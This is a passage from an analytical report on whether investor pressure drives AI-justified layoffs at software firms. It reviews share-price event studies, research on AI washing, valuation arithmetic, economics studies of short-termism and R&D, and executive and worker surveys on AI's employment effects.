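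Ma and his colleagues also looked for hidden drawbacks in the employee reviews, which came from the website Glassdoor. Comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews as a whole. In an interview for the Miami Herald's *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*, Ma identifies job security as the most negative subject. Employees feared that once they had helped their company adopt AI, it would replace them. Among the more than 3,200 firms in the researchers' tracker, those whose employees viewed AI more favourably tended to be more productive. Managers' optimism about AI had no such link with productivity.

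Ma concludes that cutting jobs in the name of AI is self-defeating because frightened employees get less out of the tools. The reviews and financial reports are consistent with that explanation, but the cause could also run the other way. Employees have good reason to like AI tools that already work well at their firm, and to fear for their jobs if the firm is struggling, whatever its AI policy. People also choose whether to write a Glassdoor review, and those with a grievance may be more likely to. Better evidence would come from following the same firms before and after a layoff and comparing them with similar firms that made no cuts. The study covers companies in general and measures productivity from financial reports, so it offers no direct evidence on whether software became less reliable.

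### Counts without a benchmark

Analysts at Goldman Sachs found a somewhat worse reaction than Ma did. Investors used to welcome layoffs made as part of a strategic restructuring and sell when layoffs were caused by falling sales. According to Fortune (2025), the analysts found that most of the recent increase in layoffs came from companies that gave harmless-sounding reasons such as automation, yet those companies' shares fell by an average of 2%. HR Grapevine's *Companies who cut jobs for 'efficiency' underperforming market rivals, Goldman finds* (2025) describes the same result as 2% below the broader market. Both versions can be right only if the market barely moved over that period. The comparison with the market is more informative, though it does not adjust for how strongly each share normally moves.

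The news channel CNBC took 23 companies that had linked layoffs to AI and compared their share prices on 15 May 2026 with those on the day each announced its layoffs. Market Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026) reports that 13 of the 23 had fallen, by an average of about 25%. Nike, which cut nearly 800 distribution workers in January and cited automation, was down about 35%. Salesforce, which makes business software, was down about 32% after cutting 4,000 workers in September 2025. Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers, had lost 54% since it cut 30% of its staff to become an "AI-first" company.

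Thirteen of the 23 companies fell, which is close to an even split. Tossing 23 coins would give 13 or more heads about a third of the time. The average fall of 25% covers only the companies that fell, so it doesn't measure how the whole group did. If the other ten had risen by 32.5% on average, the average change across all 23 would have been zero.

A raw price change also combines the effect of the layoff with the effects of everything else that happened to the company. Salesforce's fall was measured over eight months and Nike's over only about four. Market Briefs lists tariffs, the Iran war and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other pressures on these companies. The choice of benchmark also matters a great deal. The US market as a whole was reaching record highs, so Salesforce did even worse against the general market than its 32% fall suggests. But investors had turned against software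 companies. If similar companies had fallen by 25% over the same months, the layoff and every other event at Salesforce would together account for only about 7 points of its fall.

The count shows that a company cannot expect its shares to stay higher after announcing AI layoffs, but it cannot show that the layoffs caused the falls. It also includes few software companies. Market Briefs describes all 23 companies as members of the S&P 500, although Fiverr is not one.

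### The exception at Block

Block, the payments company that runs Square and Cash App, is the best-known case of investors rewarding such a cut. In February 2026 it announced that it would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000, and its founder, Jack Dorsey, cited AI as the reason. Block's shares rose by more than 20% over the following days, according to Tom's Hardware.

Several things besides AI could explain the jump. Block published its quarterly results along with the announcement, so investors may have been reacting to the earnings. It also had a large exposure to Bitcoin, which had lost about half its value in six months. Block's shares had fallen by 35% since October, and a 20% rise after that fall still leaves them 22% below where they started. Investors could also have welcomed the cut because they thought the company was badly overstaffed, whatever they believed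 about AI.

Block also cut a far larger share of its staff than most companies do. Cutting 800 jobs could hardly have changed Nike's profits, but removing about 40% of a payroll can change a company's profits greatly. The share price reaction over a few days is not evidence of whether the remaining engineers could keep the payment systems running, because investors had no more evidence about that than anyone else.

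Other managers may still treat Block as a model, since a dramatic staff cut and a 20% rise in the share price are easier to remember than dozens of announcements that didn't move share prices. Managers who do so are choosing their example because its share price rose.

### Talk about AI and spending on it

A company can also try to raise its share price by talking about AI. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (Wen and Guo, 2026) examines how investors respond to AI talk and action at about 2,300 companies listed in mainland China, using more than 45,000 quarterly observations from 2018 to mid-2025.

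The researchers measured how much companies talked about AI by counting AI terms in company reports and investor presentations. They then used an AI model that reads both images and text to compare the pictures with the words, and raised the score where the pictures did not support the words. A diagram of a specific algorithm or a measured test result received a low exaggeration score, while stock images beside grand claims received a high one. On 500 documents, the model's scores agreed fairly well with human readers' scores, with a correlation of 0.81.

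The measure of action combines a company's share of substantial patents, its spending on software and similar assets, and the share of its pay that goes to technical staff. A company counted as AI washing in a given quarter if its talk about AI ranked in the top 30% of its industry and its action stayed in the bottom half over the next four quarters. About 12% of the observations met both conditions.

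When a company talked more about AI, its action did not reliably increase afterwards. Among companies with poor access to finance, more talk preceded slightly less action. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, companies with a record of high talk and low action talked more and invested less than others in their industry. Many companies in the AI-washing group had earlier promoted blockchain and the metaverse, but no business came of it.

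Investors initially rewarded companies for talking about AI. In the week around an earnings announcement, companies that talked about it one standard deviation more than average had abnormal returns about 1.3 percentage points higher. Over 180 days, talk alone brought no clear gain, but one standard deviation more action on AI was associated with a return almost 5 points higher. Among companies in the AI-washing group, one standard deviation more talk was associated with a 180-day return about 7 points lower.

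Wen and Guo cite a similar result for US companies from Li (2025). Li found that talk about AI raised abnormal returns around earnings announcements, but over the next 180 trading days only action, measured by companies' hiring of people with AI skills, was associated with gains.

Different time horizons help explain which investors reward talk about AI. Chinese funds with high turnover bought more shares in companies that talked a lot about AI. Long-term holders, such as social security funds, responded to action instead and reduced their holdings in companies that talked but did little. Managers face incentives similar to those in Stein's model. If a company is worth $1bn, a 1.3% gain adds $13m to its value, which benefits a manager who can sell quickly but is worth nothing to one who must hold for a year.

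The long-run result is less secure than the short-run one. Wen and Guo identify an AI-washing company partly by what it invests over the following year, and the 180-day return falls inside that year. A company that loses a big customer during that time may cut investment and lose share value for the same reason, even if its statements about AI were sincere. An investor also could not have used the classification to pick shares at the time. The paper is inconsistent about timing as well. Its text places the gains at three to six months and the losses at six to twelve, but its results cover seven days and 180 days.

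Wen and Guo's measure of action also reflects general technical investment more than AI investment. A company could raise part of its score without doing any extra work, by recording more of its development costs as an asset. The study excluded software and information-technology companies because AI is part of their normal business. The finding may therefore apply better to a manufacturer that claims to use AI than to a software firm that sells AI products its customers can try.

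### Why software multiples fell

A change in how investors view a whole industry can move a company's share price much more than an announcement does, which is typically a few per cent. In 2026, shares in established software companies fell because investors feared that AI would replace the companies' products or let rivals copy them cheaply.

Investors evidently sold shares in the businesses they thought AI would hurt, rather than in everything connected with it. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), an event study of news about AI agents, found that the sharpest share price falls around 24 February were among service vendors, whose income from modernising customers' systems was most at risk if agents could do the work faster. Trading roughly doubled both in those shares and in a comparison group whose prices did not fall in the same way. The paper presents the result as exploratory,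 and it covers a small set of events.

A small change in expected growth can cause a large fall in a valuation multiple. If a company's yearly cash profit grows at a steady rate *g* forever and investors require a return of *r*, the company is worth

value = next year's cash profit / (*r* − *g*)

If investors require a 10% annual return (*r*) and expect profit to grow by 4% a year (*g*), the company is worth 16.7 times next year's profit. That multiple falls to 10 if they come to expect no growth, and to 6.7 if they expect profit to shrink by 5% a year as customers move to AI products, even if this year's profit is the same in all three cases.

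Only a large increase in margins can make up for such a fall. A company whose multiple drops from 16.7 to 10 needs 67% more profit to keep the same value. The example firm raised its operating profit by 45% when it cut 60 of its 300 engineers. In the table, its multiple drops from 15 to 10 times operating profit, and a private equity fund owns it with $150m of debt.

| | No cut | With the cut |
|---|---|---|
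| Operating profit | $20m | $29m |
| Value at 15 times | $300m | $435m |
| Value at 10 times | $200m | $290m |
| Fund's stake at 15 times | $150m | $285m |
| Fund's stake at 10 times | $50m | $140m |

At the lower multiple, the cut adds $90m of value instead of $135m, but the fund needs the gain more. The cut now reduces the fund's loss from two thirds of its original $150m stake to almost nothing. A fall in multiples can therefore increase the pressure to cut staff at indebted companies. These figures again depend on the buyer not expecting the cut to slow growth, which is less safe to assume when investors already doubt the company's future.

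Some investors see a partial recovery since the spring, but the medians quoted earlier can't confirm it. Meritech's median of 4.3 times revenue in mid-August is higher than Activant's 3.6 in May partly because the two firms define revenue differently. For a company growing at 12% a year, Meritech's 4.3 equals about 4.0 on Activant's definition. The remaining difference could reflect a modest recovery, or the fact that the two firms track different companies. Showing a recovery would require the same index, with the same definition of revenue, at both dates.

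### What AI-native firms fetch

Investors pay far more for a dollar of revenue at the best-known AI-native companies than at a typical public software company. In December 2025, Lovable, which makes the app-building tool described earlier, raised money at a valuation of $6.6bn. It had recently passed $200m of annual recurring revenue, so the valuation was about 33 times revenue, compared with a median of about 4 times for public software companies in 2026.

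Rapid growth accounts for much of that gap. Lovable's recurring revenue has since passed $400m, and at $400m the same $6.6bn valuation is 16.5 times revenue. The median for Meritech's fastest-growing group of public companies was 14.7 times. An investor who expected Lovable's revenue to double within months could have paid 33 times revenue without adding a premium for AI.

Low gross margins leave AI companies less of each dollar of revenue to pay engineers and everyone else. If Lovable keeps 52 cents of each dollar after computing costs, the average for AI products in ICONIQ's survey, its valuation of 16.5 times revenue is about 32 times gross profit. A public company at 4.3 times revenue would be valued at about 6 times gross profit if it had SAP's cloud margin of 74%. The gap between the two valuations is wider relative to gross profit than to revenue, and investors must expect growth to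 continue for years or computing to become much cheaper.

Private company valuations are also hard to compare with public share prices. In a funding round, a few investors buy a small part of the company, often with a right to get their money back first if it is later sold for less. The headline valuation applies their price to every share, including those without that right. Private companies get a new price only when they attract investors, while public companies get one every day, even when they are failing. Comparing Lovable with the median public company therefore means comparing an unusually successful company with an average one.

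*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) sorted public companies into five groups by how closely their share prices had moved with a measure of AI use over the previous 13 weeks. The group that moved most closely with AI use had high returns between January 2024 and April 2026. To test whether AI news was the cause, the study also compared the groups' abnormal returns around major model releases from five developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

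The high returns do not mean that a company can gain by adding an AI feature. The study grouped companies by how their shares behaved, not by how they described themselves. AI may also have advanced faster than investors expected during those two years, which would have raised the shares of companies that benefit from it. Today's share prices already reflect that progress, so investors who buy now would need another surprise to earn as much.

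An established software firm could therefore gain a lot from a higher multiple, but neither a new label nor a smaller payroll would obviously earn it one. The high multiples go to companies whose revenue is growing fast. The example firm would have to sell enough of an AI product to lift its growth well above 12%, and it might have dismissed the engineers who would have built that product.

### Why managers may act anyway

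Share prices do not reliably rise when companies announce AI layoffs. Most managers who cut staff only to raise the share price are therefore making a mistake, and they might stop once they notice. But the evidence suggests several reasons investor pressure could persist.

Event studies cover only companies that made an announcement, so they can miss the pressure to make one. Suppose investors assume that every software firm will soon cut a fifth of its engineers. A firm's share price would then stay the same if it made the cut and fall if it refused. Managers would face strong pressure to cut, yet a study of layoffs would find an average reaction of zero. Stein's model describes this problem, in which investors' expectations penalise a firm that behaves well. To detect it, researchers would need to find companies that investors expected to cut jobs but that kept everyone.

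Falling share prices also create pressure independent of announcements. Software firms pay engineers partly in shares. If the price drops by 40%, a firm must issue 67% more shares to give each engineer the same value in shares, which leaves existing shareholders owning less of the company. It can avoid that by employing fewer engineers. A low price also makes the firm cheaper for an activist fund or a buyout fund to acquire, and managers who fear losing their jobs may cut costs before an outsider does.

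Owners who plan to sell a whole company, like the private equity fund in the table, gain from a layoff if it raises profit and the buyer pays a multiple of that profit. Their gain doesn't depend on the stock market's reaction, so Ma's near-zero average, which comes from public companies, has little bearing on them.

Managers may also be cutting jobs for reasons unrelated to the share price. They may believe that AI tools have made some of the work unnecessary, or they may need the money. The companies in Ma's sample that laid people off before investing in AI seem to have cut payroll to fund computing. Investors still matter in that case because they want the AI product, even if they didn't ask for the layoffs. Daniel Keum, a management scholar at Columbia Business School quoted in Market Briefs, says that cost savings from AI may cancel out when every competitor makes them. Managers could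 then be right that their firm must keep up with competitors, even if shareholders are also right not to pay more for its shares.

Share-price reactions alone cannot separate these motives. If investor pressure is the cause, a firm about to miss its profit forecast, or one whose managers are about to sell shares, should cut long-term spending more than a similar firm with patient owners.

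## Whether ownership and earnings pressure reduce long-run investment

Economists cannot assign owners to companies at random, and companies that attract impatient owners may already have been different. For instance, a firm often lists on a stock exchange just after a breakthrough, so its next few years might look disappointing under any owner. The most useful studies examine pressure from sources largely unrelated to the firm's prospects. They measure research and development (R&D) spending, purchases of buildings and equipment, or patents, none of which shows directly whether software works.

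### Executives about to sell shares

Companies pay chief executives partly in shares and options that the executives cannot sell or exercise until they vest, on a date the board usually sets years ahead. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, used these dates to find quarters in which a chief executive had an unusual reason to care about the current share price. Share sales would be a worse guide, because bad news that an executive knows about may lead them both to sell shares and to cut investment.

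The sample covers 26,724 quarterly observations of US public companies, with pay data from 2006 to 2010. When the value of vesting shares and options was one standard deviation higher, the chief executive sold about $140,000 more stock that quarter. Growth in R&D and net capital spending also fell, by 0.2% of the firm's assets at an annual rate, or 11% of average investment. For the median firm, with $856m of assets, this is $1.8m a year, enough to pay nine engineers at the example firm's $200,000 each.

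Other results fit Stein's model, in which managers raise current earnings at the expense of later profits. In quarters when more equity vested, firms were more likely to issue optimistic earnings guidance, and chief executives concentrated their share sales just after that guidance. Firms were also more likely to beat analysts' forecasts by a narrow margin, but not by a wide one.

Boards probably did not time awards to vest when good projects were running out, because the result held when Edmans and colleagues counted only awards at least two years old, and few boards can predict a weak quarter that far ahead. The possibility that executives cut projects that deserved cutting is harder to rule out. The researchers found no change in operating costs relative to sales, or in sales growth, and inferred that the cuts were probably not part of a wider drive for efficiency. But a manager can cancel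 one bad project without such a drive. *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (Edmans, 2019) acknowledges that showing such cuts erode long-run value is difficult.

### Listed and private companies

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) compared listed and private US companies from 2001 to 2011. It paired each listed company with a private one in the same industry, where neither had more than twice the other's assets. Private companies increased their buildings, equipment and other fixed assets by 6.8% of total assets a year, compared with 3.7% for listed companies. Private companies also responded more to opportunity, raising investment by about 1.2% of assets when sales growth rose by 10 percentage points, compared with about 0.3% for listed companies.

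To test whether short-termism reduces investment at listed companies, Asker and colleagues measured how strongly share prices in each industry react to earnings news. Where prices did not react, listed and private companies responded equally to investment opportunities. The gap between them widened as the reaction grew stronger, and all of the change came from the listed companies. Another possible explanation for lower investment, that managers at listed companies simply prefer a quiet life to expansion, does not obviously explain this pattern.

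The comparison assumes that private owners are more patient. That is reasonable for this sample, since most of the larger private firms in the US have only a few shareholders and the controlling shareholder usually runs the business. It is much less reasonable for a software company owned by a buyout fund that plans to sell it in five years. The largest tenth of listed companies, a group that includes Microsoft and Meta, responded to investment opportunities more than the private companies did, so the result does not extend to them.

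The private-company database did not separate out R&D, the more relevant kind of investment for software. *Investment differences between public and private firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) used R&D figures from US tax returns and reached a very different result. Listed and private companies invested similar amounts in physical capital, but listed companies invested about 50% more in R&D relative to their assets. Earnings pressure reduced this difference but did not eliminate it. An earlier version, *The Long and Short of It* (2018), also followed companies that changed status. R&D made up a larger share of their investment after they listed and a smaller share after they went private.

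The two teams disagree about whether listed companies invest less overall, but both found that listed companies invest less when earnings matter more. A stock-market listing can therefore give a company more money for research while giving its managers reasons not to spend all of it.

Access to money seems to matter most when projects are expensive. In *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?*, Gilje and Taillard (2016) examined 74,670 natural gas projects and found that private companies responded less to new opportunities than listed ones did. When a project needed a lot of capital, private companies tended to sell it to a listed company. In *Financial Dependence and Innovation*, Acharya and Xu found that listed companies did more R&D and produced better patents than private ones in industries that rely on outside finance, but had no significant advantage in industries that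 finance themselves. An established payroll software firm can pay its engineers out of subscriptions, so a listing probably does little for its research, while a company that trains large AI models has far more to gain from a listing.

### Going public

Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared companies that completed an initial public offering (IPO), their first sale of shares to the public, with companies that applied for one but withdrew and stayed private. All of them had wanted to list, so they were at a similar stage of development, but the companies that withdrew might still have been weaker.

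To deal with that, Bernstein used movements in the NASDAQ in the two months after each company applied to list. A falling market leads some companies to withdraw their applications regardless of the quality of their research. Suppose two thirds of applicants list when the market rises and one third when it falls. If those who applied before a rise later produce patents that score 10 points lower on average, and the market affects patents only through the decision to list, then the extra third of companies that listed accounts for the whole difference. Listing would have lowered their scores by an average of 10 ÷ 1/3 = 30 points.

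Going public reduced the number of citations each patent received by 40% over the following five years, but did not change the number of patents. Economists use citations to measure how novel or important an invention is, because later patents cite the earlier ones they build on. As a check, Bernstein looked at market movements after companies had decided whether to go public, and these had no effect on later patents.

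Bernstein's 2011 draft covers 1,488 companies that listed and 323 that withdrew planned listings between 1985 and 2003, with software among the main industries. The draft put the fall in citations at 50%, so the estimate is somewhat sensitive to the method. Almost 30% of the withdrawals took place in 2000, when the dot-com boom ended, and investors then may have had different priorities than investors in 2026.

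Skilled inventors left after the offering, and those who stayed produced less-cited patents. Pressure from shareholders is one possible cause. In the draft, the fall in citations was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board and so had less to fear from investors. But Bernstein could not rule out that employees who had just become rich by selling shares lost interest in difficult projects.

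Newly listed companies partly made up for the loss by hiring new inventors and buying other companies. Purchased patents accounted for almost a third of their portfolios over the next five years. In *IPOs and Innovation* (2012), Bernstein warns against concluding that stock markets harm innovation overall, since the hope of a listing may encourage people to start companies, and the inventors who leave may start more.

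Patents cover only some of what companies invent, but a study of products found a similar pattern. In *Going Public*, Wies and Moorman examined 40,000 product launches by makers of packaged consumer goods. After companies listed on a stock exchange, they launched more products and more varieties of each, but fewer breakthroughs. A software company that did the same would ship many small features. That could hurt its long-run growth, though small changes to a familiar product are often easier to test than a new product.

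AI may reduce the effect. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Analytics Spurs Innovation at Newly Public Firms*, Lynn Wu, Lorin Hitt and Bowen Lou found that companies that used IPO money to expand AI analytics could avoid part of the decline in innovation. They studied AI that analyses data, so the finding may not apply to AI that writes code.

### Buyouts

If short-term shareholders cause the decline after a listing, a single controlling owner might reverse it, but critics of private equity expect the opposite because the fund has debts to pay and a sale to prepare for. *Private Equity and Long-Run Investment* (Lerner, Sorensen and Stromberg, 2010) examined patents from 472 companies that went through buyouts up to 2005. Patents they applied for after the buyout received an average of 2.49 citations in their first three years, compared with 1.99 for earlier ones, a rise of 25%.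 The rise remained when the patents were compared with others of the same year and technology. The number of patents did not appear to change, and the companies concentrated more on the fields they already knew best.

The study has nothing comparable to the market movements Bernstein used, so it does not rule out that the funds chose companies that were about to improve anyway. Lerner and colleagues think this is a minor problem because the companies' patents were cited about as often as similar patents elsewhere before the buyouts, and most of the improvement came two or three years after them.

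The main sample excludes the disk-drive maker Seagate because it held more than a quarter of all the patents. An investor group led by Silver Lake announced its buyout of Seagate in 2000. Growth in Seagate's yearly patent applications lagged that of two competitors by an average of 35 percentage points in the four years before 2000, and by 8 points in the four years from 2000. The buyout may have slowed Seagate's decline relative to those competitors.

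Most of the companies in the main sample were in older industries where patents matter less. Software now makes up a much larger share of what funds buy. According to PitchBook's *Private Equity's Exposure to the Software Reckoning* (2026), it accounted for about 18% of the value of US private equity deals in 2025, up from an average of about 14% over the past decade. Funds also now run AI programmes across the companies they own, which no fund did in 2005. The older result is a good reason to doubt that buyouts always sacrifice long-run investment, but it is weak evidence of how a software company will fare after a buyout today.

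### Decades of warnings

Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that short-termism has done much damage. *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2017) traces the complaint back at least 35 years. An essay from Chicago Booth, the university's business school, cites two Harvard professors, Robert Hayes and William Abernathy, who made it in the early 1980s. Kaplan argues that if American companies had been sacrificing their long-term prospects since then, their profits should have suffered by now, but profits have risen for decades. He also found little support for the critics in company valuations or in the record of venture capital and private equity.

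*Are US Firms and Markets Becoming More Short-Term Oriented?* cites record R&D spending as further evidence for Kaplan's argument. The market for AI companies also fits, since investors who paid 33 times revenue for Lovable were unlikely to be demanding a profit by the next quarter.

This is strong evidence against the claim that impatient investors have been steadily ruining American business, but weaker evidence against the claim that companies would have done better with more patient owners. If short-termism cost every company 5% of its profit every year, profits would still grow at the same rate from a slightly lower base, and nobody could detect the loss from the trend. An effect as small as the one Edmans and colleagues found would not show up in national figures.

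Profits also don't measure harm to customers. A company whose payroll program fails more often may keep its profit if its customers find it too costly to switch. A long record of high profits therefore doesn't show that a company's software stayed reliable.

### What research spending and patents leave out

The R&D spending these studies use is a poor measure of engineering rigour. Suppose that 60 of the example firm's 300 engineers work on testing and repair, and management moves 30 of them to a new AI product. This halves the testing and repair staff, which is risky, but R&D spending stays at $60m. If management instead closes a failed product and dismisses its 30 engineers, R&D spending falls by 10%, even though the remaining products are as well tested as before.

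R&D spending would not change if a firm dismissed the staff who keep its service running, because their pay usually counts as a cost of revenue. Investors would see a higher gross margin. Measures of physical investment can also mislead, because a company that dismissed its testers to pay for AI servers would appear to be investing more.

Patents are an even less direct measure of daily engineering work. An invention must be new to be patented, and a careful code review or a better set of tests seldom produces anything that qualifies. Software companies also keep many inventions secret. Reliability could even have improved while citations fell 40% after a listing, if engineers moved from ambitious research to improving existing products. Similarly, the new owners may have cut maintenance after buyouts even though patents got better.

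Patent data also lag too far behind to show the effects of current investor pressure. Lerner and colleagues found that the average wait for a patent was more than 30 months, and they needed three more years to count citations. At that pace, inventions from 2026 would not have a full citation record until after 2030.

Few studies in this literature measure code directly. Software Improvement Group's *SIG M&A Software Analysis Reveals Concerning Trends In Software Quality* (2024) reports that 531 software projects involved in company sales and mergers scored well below the market average for quality. Owners preparing for a sale may have neglected upkeep, but struggling companies may also be more likely to come up for sale. Without quality scores from before the owners decided to sell, these explanations can't be separated. Software Improvement Group sells this kind of analysis, so it benefits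 if buyers worry about the code.

Whether the findings on R&D carry over to testing and repair depends on how managers choose what to cut. Under Stein's model, testing may be at greater risk than R&D as a whole because it is harder to see in the accounts. But an untested release can fail within hours, while cancelled research may take years to hurt sales, so a manager who plans to sell shares next quarter has more reason to fear the failed release. Edmans and colleagues cite a 2005 survey in which 80% of managers said they would cut spending on R&D, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Managers evidently think they can postpone maintenance, but the survey covered many industries, and delaying a security fix at a software firm is riskier than delaying the painting of a factory roof.

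## What executives, employees and payroll records say

*The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005), which Edmans and colleagues cite, reports a survey of 401 executives, most of them chief financial officers, and interviews with 20. The researchers asked what a company might do, within the accounting rules, if a quarter was about to end with profit below target. At public companies, 80% of executives said they would cut discretionary spending such as R&D, advertising or maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even if this sacrificed a little value. Only 8% would change accounting assumptions. One interviewee explained that auditors can question a firm's accounting policies but cannot easily challenge its ordinary operating decisions.

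Among technology executives, 90% would reduce discretionary spending, compared with 79% in other industries, and 72% would delay a project, compared with 53%. Judging by the percentages, only about 40 technology firms answered, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

To test how much the profit target itself mattered, Graham and colleagues also asked the executives how likely their company would be to take a project with a return of 16% when investors required 12%. The average answer was 80% if the company would still exactly meet analysts' profit forecast, and 59% if it would miss the forecast by ten cents a share. The project was equally good in both cases, so a general preference for higher returns does not explain the 21-point fall, though it might explain why some executives refused the project both times.

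At public companies, 82% of executives said that meeting profit targets helps maintain or raise the share price, and 77% said it helps managers' reputations. Only 40% mentioned employees' bonuses. A stock-market listing cannot be the whole explanation, since 86% of executives at private companies would also cut discretionary spending. About 70% of the private-company executives wanted to avoid breaking the conditions of their loans, compared with 27% at public companies. Only 46 private firms took part, but the result suggests that a software company carrying debt from a buyout could face similar pressure from its lenders.

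Graham and colleagues suspect that the true figures are higher, because executives may not want to admit to destroying value. But 15 of the 20 interviewees thought that every company would or should take such steps if the sacrifice was small, so the admission may not have embarrassed them much. A larger problem for software is that the question grouped maintenance with advertising and R&D in a single answer. An executive who would cut advertising but never testing would have given the same answer as one who would cut both.

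### AI's effects according to executives

At the start of 2026, few executives could see any effect of AI on their firms' results, though a firm that cuts staff because AI does their work should be able to see one. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta ran the survey in the United States, the central banks of Britain and Germany ran it in their countries, and Macquarie University ran it in Australia. Executives in the American and British panels took part without pay, and staff checked by telephone that they held the jobs they claimed.

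The researchers asked how AI had affected the number of employees and "the volume of sales per employee" over the past three years, and what executives expected over the next three. Executives chose among five answers, from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%. On sales per employee, 89% reported no effect, and more than 90% reported none on employment. The average effects were as follows:

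| | Sales per employee, past 3 years | Employment, past 3 years | Sales per employee, next 3 years | Employment, next 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four countries | +0.3% | 0.0% | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| United States | +0.2% | −0.1% | +2.3% | −1.2% |
| United Kingdom | +0.3% | −0.1% | +1.9% | −1.4% |
| Germany | +0.2% | +0.1% | +0.9% | −0.1% |
| Australia | +0.5% | +0.3% | +0.9% | +0.1% |
| UK information and communications | +0.8% | −0.2% | +2.8% | −1.3% |

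These averages probably understate the gains at the firms that benefited most. Yotzov and colleagues counted every large effect as 7.5%, so a software company that doubled its sales per employee would add no more to the average than one that gained 6%. Sales per employee also leave out engineering gains that have not yet brought in revenue. If a team uses AI to write tests twice as fast but the company's sales per employee stay the same, the correct survey answer is "no effect".

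The survey has no separate category for software firms. The closest is British information and communications, which also includes telephone companies, broadcasters and publishers. Its executives reported the largest gains in sales per employee of any British industry and expected the largest future gains. But they forecast a 1.3% fall in jobs, which is close to the British average.

The example firm cuts a fifth of its engineers, but executives expected AI to reduce employment by far less. Across the four countries, 26% expected some reduction over three years, but only 8% expected a reduction of more than 5%. A smaller group of British firms that expected cuts thought about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. These forecasts may already be out of date, because AI coding tools improved quickly during 2026. British executives had also become more pessimistic during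 2025, when the fall in employment they forecast grew from 0.8% to 1.4%.

Executives can also believe that AI has helped more than their own figures imply. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 750 US finance executives at the end of 2025. On average, they thought AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% that year. The changes in revenue and employment that they attributed to AI implied a smaller gain, of about 0.8% in finance and other highly skilled services and 0.4% in most other industries.

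Baslandze and colleagues think the extra revenue may arrive later, or that AI may have improved quality in ways that sales do not yet reflect. Executives may also overrate tools they agreed to pay for. Even the higher estimate would not justify the example firm's cut of 60 people, because a 1.8% gain across 300 engineers frees the time of about five. Engineers may gain much more from AI than the average employee does, but a manager would need evidence from the engineering department to know that.

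Executives at large companies in this survey expected AI to reduce their workforce, while those at smaller companies expected modest growth. The executives also expected clerical work to shrink and skilled technical jobs, including engineering, to make up a larger share of all jobs. An engineering cut that a software firm blames on AI would be contrary to that general expectation.

### Pressure to show savings

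Yotzov and colleagues asked about AI's effects but not whether a board or an investor had demanded savings. Mark Ma, the business professor who studied reactions to layoffs, argues in Fortune that heavy spending on AI leads to this demand, because managers at a listed company then have to show a return and cutting payroll is a quick way to do so. His account of managers' incentives is plausible, but it rests on his own reasoning rather than on managers' survey responses.

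SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) cites Tori Paulman, an analyst at the technology research and advisory firm Gartner, for the claim that more than half of Gartner's enterprise clients had been given a savings target to meet through AI. If so, many companies decided how much to save before they knew what the tools could do. It is unclear from the claim whether investors, directors or chief executives set the targets. Gartner's clients may also be unusual, since managers with difficult targets have more reason to pay for advice.

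Baslandze and colleagues found some evidence of other motives. Firms with larger revenue gains per employee tended to have invested in AI to develop better products or reach customers, more than to reduce costs. Executives who want new products may still be responding to investors, who reward growth more than margin, but this pressure gives a firm a reason to keep its engineers.

Asking executives whether investors made them cut jobs would not give a reliable answer, because they can claim credit for cuts they are proud of and blame the board for cuts they regret. The project question in the 2005 survey suggests a better method, which is to describe the same engineering team and AI tools to two groups of executives and tell only one group that a large shareholder wants a higher margin. The difference in how many jobs the two groups would cut would then measure the effect of the shareholder's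 demand, at least on what executives say they would do.

### Employees' expectations and reports of rehiring

Employees are more optimistic than executives about how AI will affect employment at their firms. Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to about 3,000 US workers in December 2025. The workers expected AI to increase employment at their firms by about 0.5% over three years, while US executives expected a fall of 1.2%. Executives know more about hiring plans, so their forecast is probably the better guide to what firms intend.

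The workers were also more hopeful than people who mention AI in Glassdoor reviews. The survey covered all occupations and its questions were about jobs and sales, so it does not show whether software engineers trust AI-written code or have enough time to review it.

Other surveys suggest that firms regret some of their cuts. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by the research firm Forrester that 55% of employers regret laying off workers for AI. The figure is hard to interpret without the number of employers and the wording of the question, because "regret" could mean anything from wishing the firm had handled the layoffs better to seeing the product fail. Forrester also sells advice to companies making these decisions.

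SHL, which sells tests for job candidates and employees, commissioned an online survey of 2,036 employed adults in June and July 2026. Of the 1,029 Americans, 19% said their employer had laid them off or replaced them because of AI and later asked them to come back, as did 13% of the 1,007 respondents in Britain. SmarterArticles points out that workers may not know the real reason for a layoff, and that being asked to return is not the same as being rehired.

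The American figure is also too large to take literally. US employers have about 159 million people on their payrolls, so 19% would be about 30 million. Cuts on that scale would be hard to reconcile with the fact that about nine in ten US executives surveyed in November 2025 reported no effect of AI on employment. Some respondents in the 19% may have counted a change of duties, or a layoff that had little to do with AI.

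Forrester and Gartner also disagree about what rehiring will cost. Forrester expects firms to quietly rehire for half of the jobs cut in layoffs blamed on AI, but abroad or at much lower pay. Gartner expects that firms will need to rehire 30% of such workers by 2029, probably at a higher cost than before. The difference matters to a software firm because cheaper replacements would have to learn the code that returning, better-paid engineers already know.

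### Headcount at firms that buy AI

Payroll records avoid faulty memories and self-serving answers. *AI Isn't Killing Jobs* (Wood, 2026) describes a study by Ara Kharazian, Lisa Simon and Ryan Stevens that matched AI spending with employee counts at 21,559 US firms. Ramp, which provides company payment cards and pays bills, supplied the spending data, and Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, supplied the employee counts. Both companies benefit from publicity for their data, and Ramp does more business when its customers spend more.

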